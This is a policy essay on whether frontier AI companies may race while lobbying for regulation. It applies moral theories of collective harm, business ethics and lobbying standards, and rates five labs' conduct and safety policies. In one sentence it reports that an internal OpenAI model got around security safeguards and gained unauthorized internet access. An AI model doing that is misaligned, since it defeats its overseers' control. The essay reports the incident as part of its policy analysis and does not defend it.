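Johnson discusses a case that fits the AI race better than the pasture does. People are throwing pebbles onto a pile on top of an innocent man. No single pebble hurts him, but enough of them will crush him, and no one person can save him by holding back. The reasoning about the herder implies that nobody would have a duty to hold back her pebble. Johnson doesn't want to accept this, and replies that people already agree not to help kill the innocent, because they widely share that moral belief, but have no such agreement about how many sheep to put on a pasture that used to have plenty of grass.

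This matters because the herders mostly harm each other. They all share in the profits as well as the damage, and they can settle it among themselves. An AI company's employees and investors share the risk of a catastrophe with billions of people who own no stock in the company and never agreed to the risk. If those people are like the man under the pile, the company already has a duty not to add to the danger, whether or not Congress has acted.

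The comparison is imperfect because enough pebbles are certain to kill him, while many experts doubt that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe at all. He also gets nothing from the pebbles, while the public might get new medicines from AI. Societies let companies impose some risk on people who haven't agreed to it, as airlines do on people who live under flight paths, but someone other than the company usually decides how much risk is acceptable. Companies that ask for regulation are saying that nobody has yet done this properly for AI. Until somebody does, a company that believes it is adding to a serious risk of mass death can't treat the absence of a rule as permission.

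Johnson also considers what the people with the pebbles stand to gain or lose. If a dictator threatens to kill the families of those who refuse, Johnson would be inclined to excuse them, as in Aristotle's example of a captain who throws cargo overboard to save his ship in a storm. He treats the offer of a reward differently, because "Greed does not excuse one from moral obligations." The distinction is less clear when someone needs the reward to feed her children.

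How far competition excuses a frontier developer depends on what it would lose by delaying. A startup that would go bankrupt if it missed one product cycle has something like the captain's excuse, although bankruptcy is a much smaller evil than a person's death, since the employees can find other jobs. A company that would survive a delay but earn less is giving up a reward, which excuses very little. Many real decisions lie between the two, because investors may abandon a company that falls behind long before it runs out of customers. That is a reason to examine how a particular delay would affect the company instead of accepting "competition" as an excuse in every case.

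Profit also makes it risky to let advocacy stand in for restraint. If racing earns a company an extra $2 billion a year, and lobbying is all it owes until a law passes, then a two-year delay earns it an extra $4 billion. This may bias even a sincere company's judgment, so that it keeps finding another defect to fix in each bill. A driver who campaigns for a gas tax also saves money until it passes, but she saves little and has hardly any power to delay it.

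### When stopping would make things worse

Part of the argument does carry over. If a company stops, the remaining work may be more dangerous because its rivals may be less careful.

In the example of the five companies, suppose that each unit of the careful company's work creates 1 unit of danger, and each unit of its rivals' work creates 2. Before the company stops, the total danger is 180, with 20 from the company and 160 from its rivals. After it stops, the rivals do 90 units of work instead of 80, so the company has given up its whole business and the total danger is still 180. If its rivals' work were three times as dangerous as its own, stopping would raise the total from 260 to 270. If their work were only one and a half times as dangerous, stopping would lower the total from 140 to 135.

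| Share of the company's work that rivals replace | Total effort after it stops | Stopping increases the danger if rivals' work is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | Never |
| A quarter | 85 | More than 4 times as dangerous |
| Half | 90 | More than twice as dangerous |
| Three quarters | 95 | More than 1.33 times as dangerous |
| All | 100 | More dangerous at all |

A company has a reason not to stop if its rivals would take over most of its work and do it much less safely. Stopping would then make things worse, and neither Hourdequin's appeal to integrity nor Young's theory gives the company a good reason to do it.

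But a company is badly placed to judge this about itself. Its staff know their own precautions in detail but hear mostly about their rivals' accidents. If two companies each believe the other is more than twice as dangerous, at least one of them is wrong, and perhaps both. A company that relies on this reasoning should be able to cite evidence that outsiders can check, such as audits that compare its safety practices with those of its rivals.

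The reasoning is also about stopping altogether. It applies much less to a company that stays in the race but delays one release, or waits a few weeks before using a new model to build the next one. Rivals gain less from such steps, and the company keeps its researchers and customers. Johnson accepts that restraint is harder to refuse when it requires giving up little. He compares it to a bet, which becomes more reasonable when the stake is smaller or when others are more likely to join in. A small step by one of five companies may well meet both conditions.

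### When would advocacy be enough?

For advocacy to take the place of restraint, all of the following would have to be true:

- The company's restraint would not reduce the danger much, because its rivals would replace nearly all of the work or do it much less safely.
- Its example would not make rivals noticeably more willing to slow down, or legislators more willing to act.
- Restraint would threaten its survival, or its ability to work for the rule, and not just its profits.
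- Its own models would not be unacceptably dangerous by themselves.
- It would be making a serious effort to get the rule, in proportion to its influence.

A small developer some way behind the leaders might meet these conditions. If it does 1 percent of frontier work and rivals would quickly replace that work, slowing down would achieve almost nothing and might ruin the company. The leading companies can hardly meet all the conditions, because they do too much of the work for rivals to replace it easily, and other companies and governments pay close attention to what they do. They may still have good reasons not to stop completely, but they can't claim that pressing for a law leaves them free to race as fast as they would if the dangers they warn about didn't exist.

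A company that obstructs an effective rule can't use this argument to excuse its own lack of restraint, whatever its size. Johnson excuses the herder from cutting her herd because she can do more good by working for an agreement. If she works against the agreement, she no longer has that excuse. Johnson says that we can't expect companies to make costly sacrifices alone, but in the same passage he writes that firms that actively oppose agreements that could "level the playing field" and effectively address the problem "fully deserve our condemnation."

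Obstructing regulation also undermines the company's excuse that its rivals will race whatever it does. That excuse is reasonable for a company that can't influence its rivals, but one that helps defeat a law that would have slowed them could have influenced them and chose not to. Hobbes's argument doesn't support the company either, because he excused people from keeping the peace only while they had no assurance that others would keep it too, and a binding law provides that assurance.

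This doesn't oblige a company to support every bill with "AI safety" in its title. The duty is to work for an effective agreement, so a company may oppose a bill that would do no good, or try to replace a bill with something at least as strong. A company that opposes a bill may also lose only the part of its excuse that the bill would have addressed. SB 1047, for example, would have required safety tests but set no speed limit. OpenAI opposed it without backing a comparable federal bill, so it could not afterward defend a rushed test by saying that no law made its rivals test properly, though it could still say that no law limited their speed. The same would have applied to Anthropic if Congress had passed its leaked draft and states had then been unable to suspend a dangerous model.

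Fighting a rule can hurt more careful companies too. Johnson points out that when firms expect an environmental law, some prepare early to gain an advantage once everyone has to comply. If opponents then defeat the law, those firms have wasted what they spent and normally can't earn it back in the market. An AI company that had hired auditors and lengthened its tests in expectation of SB 1047 would have concluded from the veto that it should have waited.

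## What would sincere advocacy for coordination require?

Working for a common rule can excuse a company from some restraint only if the work is serious, and a company judging its own effort will tend to set a low standard. A principle in business ethics about which laws a competitor may fight, and the methods climate investors use to compare companies' lobbying with their promises, together suggest eight tests that outsiders can apply to an AI company.

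### Heath's rules of competition

In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), the philosopher Joseph Heath compares business to sport. Athletes try to beat each other, and companies may likewise drive hard bargains and take a rival's customers, although we would think badly of someone who treated friends that way. Heath thinks companies have this freedom because competition serves a purpose, which is to push prices toward the level at which society makes the best use of its resources. The freedom doesn't cover ways of making money that defeat that purpose.

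Economists call it a market failure when competition produces waste. A common kind is an externality, a cost that a company imposes on other people without paying for it. Suppose a developer skips a month of safety testing, which saves it $50 million and adds $200 million to the expected damage to outsiders. It can now charge less than a careful rival, though society is $150 million worse off. The rival has to skip the testing too or lose customers. Heath warns that competition can quickly become a "race to the bottom" in this way.

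Heath concludes that companies should neither exploit market failures nor oppose new rules meant to correct them. His examples include the oil companies that fought the ban on leaded gasoline and the American carmakers that fought compulsory seat belts and catalytic converters. He calls such lobbying "doubly unethical" because the companies first profited from a market failure and then spent money to preserve it.

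Heath accepts that competition sometimes excuses bad conduct, though it doesn't make the conduct permissible. He concedes, in a passage quoted in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (Endörfer and Larue 2024), that any firm that was alone in following his rules "would be quickly eliminated from the marketplace." But this excuse is much weaker for lobbying. A developer that tests for an extra month on its own loses a month of sales to its rivals. If it declines to fight a law that makes everyone test for an extra month, its rivals lose the month too. *Markets, Games, and Lobbying*, a paper that applies Heath's theory, concludes that lobbying is impermissible but conditionally excusable. One plausible excuse is that a rival is already lobbying for an exemption, and the company is lobbying only to block that exemption.

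Endörfer and Larue object that firms often can't tell whether they are exploiting a market failure. This is a serious problem for AI because nobody knows how much damage a month of testing prevents. If it prevented $20 million in damage instead of the $200 million in the example, a law requiring the test would cost more than it saved, and a company could oppose it in good conscience.

The objection is less helpful to companies that have described the danger themselves. Endörfer and Larue suggest a narrower duty, which is not to exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction, so they can hardly call the harm unforeseeable. Meta's chief executive did not sign, so he could more consistently say he doubts the danger, whether or not he is right.

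Heath's rule also needs an exception for bad laws, because a bill meant to correct a market failure can make things worse. *Moving Beyond Market Failure* similarly criticizes Heath for treating harmful rent-seeking (using politics to obtain unearned profits) as a market failure when it is a government failure. A reasonable amendment would let a company oppose a regulation that would correct a serious market failure if the company proposes another that would correct it about as well.

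That still leaves companies a lot of room to interpret their own duties. *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy* (Bennett, 2022) raises this problem for Heath's theory and argues that managers should seek democratic guidance. For AI, this means a company can tell legislators how likely it thinks a disaster is but shouldn't decide for the public how much risk is acceptable.

Under Heath's fuller list of rules, set out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, companies also must not seek protectionist measures or erect barriers to new competitors, so a company can't satisfy the rules by backing just any law that hurts its rivals. On this view, Anthropic's support for export controls on chips is acceptable only if the controls are really needed for safety, as Amodei argues they are.

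### How investors judge climate lobbying

In March 2022 investors launched the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying, whose 14 indicators for companies cover commitments, governance and actions (Embedding Project, *The Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying*). Jessop (2022) reported for Reuters that the investors behind it managed $130 trillion, and that companies that ignored the standard risked a shareholder vote on their lobbying.

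Under the standard described in ESG Today's *Investor Group Launches Standard to Assess and Guide Corporate Climate Lobbying*, a company publicly commits to lobby in line with the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. It also checks whether its trade groups do the same, discloses its support for them, and acts if they lobby against the goal. This closes a loophole that lets a company praise a climate law while paying a trade group that tries to defeat it.

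The think tank InfluenceMap ran the first assessment under the standard, a pilot on carmakers. In its wider work, it collects evidence such as companies' websites, executives' statements and submissions to governments. Its analysts score each piece on a five-point scale from strong support for climate policy to opposition. They score a company's trade groups separately and combine the results into a letter grade. They also measure how actively the company lobbies. A company that occasionally praises a carbon tax but regularly lobbies against it should therefore get a poor grade.

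ICCR (2023), a coalition of investors, reported that no company had earned excellent grades for its climate lobbying, though some had shown leadership in one or two areas. *Company lobbying and climate change* (Sullivan, Black and colleagues, 2022) recommended that governments consider ways to make this lobbying transparent. Transparency would help raters, who can't score lobbying they don't know about.

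AI policy has no agreed target, like the 1.5°C limit on global warming, against which to judge lobbying. A rater can compare an AI company's lobbying with what the company itself has asked for, but then a company that never asks for anything can't fail. So a fair rater also has to check whether the company supports rules that would reduce the danger.

Investors may also have less influence over AI companies. One shareholder proposal on climate lobbying had won six majority votes since 2020, according to *New Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying calls on companies to align*. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so other shareholders can't outvote him.

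### The AI Safety Index

The closest equivalent for AI is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its July edition grades nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and a panel of seven outside experts. One indicator tracks what each company has done about AI safety laws, including through trade groups.

That indicator isn't graded separately but is one of ten in an area called Information Sharing, in which Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. The panel could weight the indicators however it liked, so a company could earn a good grade for publishing its models' instructions while lobbying badly. Two of the ten indicators record whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the institute's statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and a company may have good reasons to refuse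 either.

The institute also isn't a neutral judge, since it published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. One of the seven panelists founded Encode, the group whose lawyer OpenAI subpoenaed. The institute says it chose panelists without conflicts of interest, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether this connection affected OpenAI's grade.

The evidence behind the grades is more useful than the grades. It shows, for example, that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed Illinois' SB 315, the law requiring outside audits, while a trade group that includes Google and Meta opposed it. But the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so Anthropic's B+ doesn't reflect the weak federal bill that leaked in October.

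### Publishing positions and offering replacements

A company that sincerely wants a law should publish its position on major bills, along with any bill text it gives to legislators. Summaries leave out the details that determine whether a law works. Outside lawyers found serious problems in Anthropic's draft bill within days of the leak. If Anthropic had published the draft, the lawyers could have found those problems before congressional offices started reading it.

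A well-meaning company might still want to keep a draft bill private for a while. Legislators sometimes ask for confidential technical help, and opponents can use a clumsy sentence in an early version to defeat a bill before its sponsor has gathered any votes. These reasons justify working privately with one office on a first draft, but they are poor reasons for secrecy once the company is showing the text around Congress.

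When a company opposes a bill, it should name the clause it objects to and offer a replacement that serves the same purpose. If a bill requires developers to report accidents within 72 hours, extending the deadline to 15 days would still get accidents reported, though it could be too slow in an emergency. Replacing a safety test before release with a right to sue after a disaster would do much less to prevent disasters. OpenAI's response to SB 1047 was weaker still, because the company preferred federal law but named no federal bill that would have required similar tests.

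Legislators introduce far more AI bills than any company could redraft, so it's fair to apply this test only to bills that a company actively opposes. Some bills can't be fixed, and if a company thinks it is opposing one of those, it can point to a better bill or write one. A company that says a law is urgently needed but opposes the only serious bill and suggests no alternative is in effect asking for delay.

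### Accepting limits while ahead

A company should support rules that bind it while it is in the lead. Musk deserves credit for supporting SB 1047, but xAI was still catching up, so he had less to lose than a leader would have. A leader's support is weaker evidence of sincerity when the rule would preserve its lead, as a mandatory 90-day wait between models for every company would. It is stronger evidence when the rule would bind the leader first, such as a test that applies once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

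In his November essay, Amodei backs three bills to restrict China, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. For the rules that would bind Anthropic, he offers what he calls "an early outline" of possible legislation. The outline is demanding, but it would be more convincing if he also backed a specific domestic bill.

A careful leading developer could reasonably oppose a rule that covered it but not a reckless rival. A threshold based on computing power might have this effect if the rival had found a way to train dangerous models while staying below it. In that case, the leading developer should ask legislators to cover the rival as well, because defeating the rule would leave neither company covered.

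### Trade groups and political money

Companies should apply the climate investors' rule about trade groups to AI by publishing a list of the groups they pay, saying publicly when a group opposes a law they support, and leaving if it keeps doing so. The Future of Life Institute reports that TechNet, which represents Google, opposed SB 53, and that Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act through several affiliated groups. Meta has at least been fairly open about disliking such laws. Google DeepMind's position is harder to defend because Hassabis has welcomed a plan for outside evaluators and limits on speed while groups that represent Google oppose milder rules.

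A trade group may be useful to a company on taxes, patents and other issues, and a company that quits can no longer argue against the group's AI policy from inside. But the company can stay a member and send legislators a one-page letter saying that the group doesn't speak for it on a particular AI bill.

Executives' personal political donations are a harder case. Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI's president helps fund, had spent almost $16 million by May 2026, and it campaigns against rules such as mandatory safety testing before release. OpenAI's head of global affairs says the company does not directly fund any super PACs. California law bars employers from controlling their employees' politics, so OpenAI may not be able to stop its president from funding the group. It can still say plainly that it disagrees with the group and which testing laws it supports.

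### Keeping the request steady

A company should ask for as much when a law is close to passing as it did when the law was a distant prospect. Asking carries little risk until then, so a retreat at that point is evidence of how sincere the request was. Anthropic was right to accept a final version of SB 1047 that met only some of its conditions. But in 2026 it retreated, taking to Congress a text weaker than the framework it had published in June.

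Sincere companies also change their requests, because they learn something or because a bill's sponsor needs more votes. It matters who proposes the change. If a senator says a bill will fail unless the fine falls from $10 million to $5 million, a company that agrees has compromised, but one that proposes the cut before anyone asks has weakened its own request. A company could make such changes easier to judge by publishing, before negotiations start, the weakest version of the law it would support.

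### Giving legislators the evidence

Legislators can't set sensible thresholds unless they know what models can do and what has gone wrong, and developers hold most of this information. A company that asks for a law should therefore give legislators its test results and its reports of serious accidents and near misses, including results that make its products look dangerous.

Developers vary a lot in what they commit to report. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on criminals and governments misusing its models, but it told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. California law now requires some notification anyway, within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require it within 72 hours. Anthropic has a written procedure for reporting incidents to the authorities. Google DeepMind says it "aims" to tell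 governments if a model poses a serious risk that it hasn't dealt with, and Meta promises officials summaries of its internal risk assessments "as appropriate." The institute found no such commitment from xAI.

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of how a model helped someone design a virus could help the next person do it, and some test results would reveal trade secrets. Confidential briefings with a public summary would solve most of this. A harder problem is that, after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, a company could worry that an honest report would give a hostile government an excuse to do the same to it. Reporting to an agency with clear rules and a quick right of appeal would reduce that worry, so a company that has it should ask Congress to create such an agency.

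### Coordination and antitrust law

Competing AI developers that want to slow down together face an antitrust problem. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts normally hold agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output illegal without considering their justifications. A pact to release AI models more slowly resembles an agreement to limit output.

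Good intentions may not protect an agreement between AI developers to slow down from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and the engineers could not reopen the question in court. This strictness is sensible because companies that are allowed to coordinate for safety might also agree to delay safety improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case.

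They can still do a good deal lawfully:

- They can lobby together for a law, which the Supreme Court has protected since 1961 even when the law would hurt competitors.
- They can share information about safety. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.
- They can describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favorable answer, called a business review letter, does not stop states or private parties from suing, and private winners can collect triple damages.
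- They can ask Congress for a narrow exemption, preferably one that lets officials supervise the agreement and ends it after a few years.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the Frontier Model Forum said in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but it didn't say which members or what they had shared. The agreement covers only information, so it doesn't limit the speed of development. A company that says antitrust law prevents it from coordinating on pace should be able to show that it has asked for permission. Amodei has asked governments to support such coordination, which is a start, but it is unknown whether any of the five companies has submitted a specific agreement for review.

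A sincere company should also state in advance what it will do if others agree. The institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and that Hassabis has said he would support a pause. But these offers depend on several well-funded companies, including Chinese ones, stopping simultaneously on the same verifiable terms. The companies haven't said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. An offer like this commits a company to very little, because its conditions may never be met.

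A more useful offer would name the smallest group of rivals whose agreement would be enough for a company to act. It could say that if three named rivals accept the same inspectors, then within a month it will begin waiting 90 days before using each new model for AI research. If the danger is high enough that each company would slow down once it trusted the others to do so, several such offers could end part of the race.

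An offer this specific could break the law. The Federal Trade Commission treats an invitation to collude as illegal even if nobody accepts. In 2006 it charged that Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, had used a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell an AI company to keep its offer vague. The company can avoid much of the risk by publishing the offer as a proposal to the government, either as a draft law or as a plan for the Justice Department to review.

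### How five companies do

The table applies the tests to the public record up to early December 2026. It counts Google's lobbying as Google DeepMind's because Google owns the laboratory.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes positions and bill text | Partly: published letters | Partly: published frameworks, but its draft bill leaked | Partly: published comments to government | Partly: positions known, bill text unknown | Mostly not: silent on most bills |
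| Offers equal replacements when opposing | No, on SB 1047 | Partly: offered detailed but weaker text | Unknown | Partly: named clauses, replacement unknown | Unknown |
| Supports rules that bind it while ahead | Partly: backed SB 315, fought SB 1047 | Mostly, except for its draft bill | No, on SB 1047 | No, on SB 1047 and the RAISE Act | Unknown: backed SB 1047 while behind |
| Aligns trade groups and money | No: its president funds opponents of testing laws | Mostly: funds supporters, trade groups unknown | No: its groups opposed SB 53 and SB 315 | No: its groups and super PACs oppose state rules | Unknown |
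| Keeps requests steady | No: dropped licensing | Partly: steady on SB 1047, weaker in 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: Musk backed SB 1047 near passage |
| Discloses evidence of risk | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly: promised summaries | Unknown |
| Seeks lawful coordination | Partly: shares safety information | Partly: also asks for government support | Partly: shares safety information | Partly: shares safety information | Unknown |
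| States what it will do if others agree | Partly: no clear terms | Partly: no clear terms | Partly: no clear terms | Unknown | Unknown |

Anthropic does best on these tests, though it passes none without qualification. It has also asked for more than the others, so it has more chances to fall short of what it has said. Meta does poorly but is harder to accuse of hypocrisy, because it has rarely asked for binding rules. On Heath's view, that is only a partial defense, because opposing a rule that corrects a serious market failure is wrong whether or not the company once asked for it.

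The unknowns should count neither for nor against a company. Musk has warned for years that AI could kill everyone, and xAI could fill in most of its column by publishing a few letters and a list of its trade groups.

The tests also differ in importance. A company could publish every letter, brief every senator and leave every trade group, and still do great harm by defeating the one bill that would have worked. Offering an equal replacement and accepting limits while ahead should therefore count most. Companies may soon have to do both. If the Congress that takes office in January 2027 turns Amodei's plan for pacing into a bill with a waiting period and penalties, each company will have to support those clauses or propose others that would slow it down just as much.

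## What does a developer still owe while no binding rule exists?

A company could do well on all those tests and still have no law to obey. Congress might reject the bill or take years to pass it, while new AI models arrive every few months. Until a law passes, the company decides for itself how fast to go. Anthropic set out how it makes that decision in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped a promise to pause.

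### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

The promise already had an exception in the October 2024 version. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge how large the overall risk was and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

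Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

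Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. The table shows what it has committed to do when its safeguards are not good enough. The newer promises cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Before 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead |
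| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, unless it used the exception | No promise, but it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row matches how the companies describe the AI race, and Anthropic now promises nothing in that case. The other promises also depend on Anthropic's judgment. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind, or "strong evidence" that every close competitor is careful, and it will rarely have either about companies that keep their best models secret.

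These clauses now concern real events. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That month, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. But every company has that freedom, and a promise is useful because it limits that freedom. A board member wrote that the new system avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens once he heard them. A company that decides whether to pause only once a valuable model is ready will be deciding when it is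 most tempted to continue.

A fair defense of the change is that, if Anthropic would have broken its promise under pressure, withdrawing it beforehand was more honest. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought it would be odd to read an earlier promise to delay "if needed" as applying only when others delayed too. That suggests some people had relied on a stronger promise than the company was willing to keep.

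The new policy also keeps a link between racing and advocacy. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals create most of the danger anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and report what it did to encourage regulation. If that argument is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must both approve the report. The procedure is sensible, but a short list of meetings with legislators would satisfy the reporting rule, and the 2024 footnote called for more than that.

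OpenAI and Google DeepMind also said that their safeguards might depend on what rivals do. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

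OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Google DeepMind's, but they could still let the least careful company lead the others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose four companies have safeguards worth 10 points each, and one drops to 3. If the other three each judge that lowering their own safeguards would add little to the overall risk, they could all drop to 4 and still claim to be more careful than the first. Each judgment might be right on its own, but together they would remove most of the protection.

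### What the companies have actually delayed

Companies have delayed more than these policies require. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). It delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). OpenAI didn't wait for a law or for its rivals in either case. But both delays followed accidents, so they are closer to responses to particular failures than to a general slowdown in development.

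Anthropic put off its next model's pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) from November until at least January. It also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. The company says these November delays were not a response to any incident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the pretraining delay helped the company move people to security work and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

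In a separate experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. During that time, the company can still test the model and use it for other work, and people and older models can continue the research. The wait doesn't postpone the next training run or require Anthropic to hold back a release.

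Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time each delay would gain.

| Delay | What waits | Median estimate of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | Use of a new frontier model to improve future ones | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days, Amodei's suggestion for a law | The same | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 months later |
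| At least six weeks, once | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |

The estimates for the two waiting periods assume that companies keep applying them as AI speeds up, and all the figures are very uncertain, but the difference between six weeks and three days is still informative. Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run waits, so they can start it in January with better methods and make up most of the lost time. A wait before using the new model, however, slows the research itself. If Anthropic wants to slow the race, lengthening the 14-day wait would probably do more than another pretraining delay, though the pretraining delay may have been worth it for the security work alone.

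The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that the waits would gain 84 days in total, even if AI escapes human control only after six more generations of models and nothing else progresses during the waits. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, but he now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

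Anthropic has gone furthest on outside scrutiny. The embedded evaluators it promised in September are meant to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and finished models. Amodei says this work has begun. METR's November findings show that an evaluator with access to internal information can publish uncomfortable conclusions, including that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. They also show the limits of a voluntary arrangement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

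### The White House Accord

The six companies behind the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have made a common promise without a law. Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

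- Controls during training and deployment would watch for dangerous capabilities and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team would check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls too.
- An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from all of them.

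The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering it.

The accord doesn't legally bind anyone. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that told customers or investors it was complying when it wasn't might face a lawsuit for deceiving them, but it would not face one merely for leaving the accord. A committee of the company's own board oversees the work, and the board also has a duty to shareholders who may want the next model quickly.

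Still, a company that signed the accord can no longer say that using outside auditors would put it at a disadvantage against its main American rivals. Those rivals have all promised to use them too, though Chinese developers did not sign, so a signatory that delays has to explain why it is the exception.

### Should one company stop?

In December 2026, Amodei held that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that a verifiable global pause that included China should be accepted. In his November essay, he wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." Unlike the Responsible Scaling Policy, this promise makes no exception for when rivals are careless. It is hard to reconcile with the policy's reasoning, because rivals would carry on whatever Anthropic came to believe about safety. The promise would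 be more useful if outsiders knew what evidence would change his mind.

Some of his staff are less confident. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Axios reported in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Keeping a model internal might protect the public from criminals who would misuse it, but the company could still use it to build a more dangerous one.

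Häggström wants companies to stop unconditionally. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, whatever others do. Supporters call this SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness." The writer Scott Alexander argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, criticized Alexander's argument.

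Häggström's principle is right if stopping delays the disaster. Whether it does depends on how much of the work rivals take over and how carefully they do it, as the example of the five companies showed. But stopping could also have a political effect that such calculations leave out. If a leading developer gave up its most valuable product because it thought the product might kill everyone, legislators would find its warning much harder to dismiss as marketing. This could work only once, and if it didn't work, the company would have much less influence afterwards.

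Lifland hopes the pause he favors would have a similar effect abroad by showing China that the United States is serious. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. This makes the pause less risky than stopping for good, although a single company can't negotiate with China and would need the government to use the time to do so.

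In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies. Departures could slow a company that can't easily replace its researchers, and those who leave can work for evaluators or regulators, who need staff who understand frontier models. The danger is that the people who worry least will be the ones who stay. Someone who can block an unsafe release, or whose warnings management takes seriously, may do more good by staying, but someone whose job is mainly to make the company look careful should probably leave.

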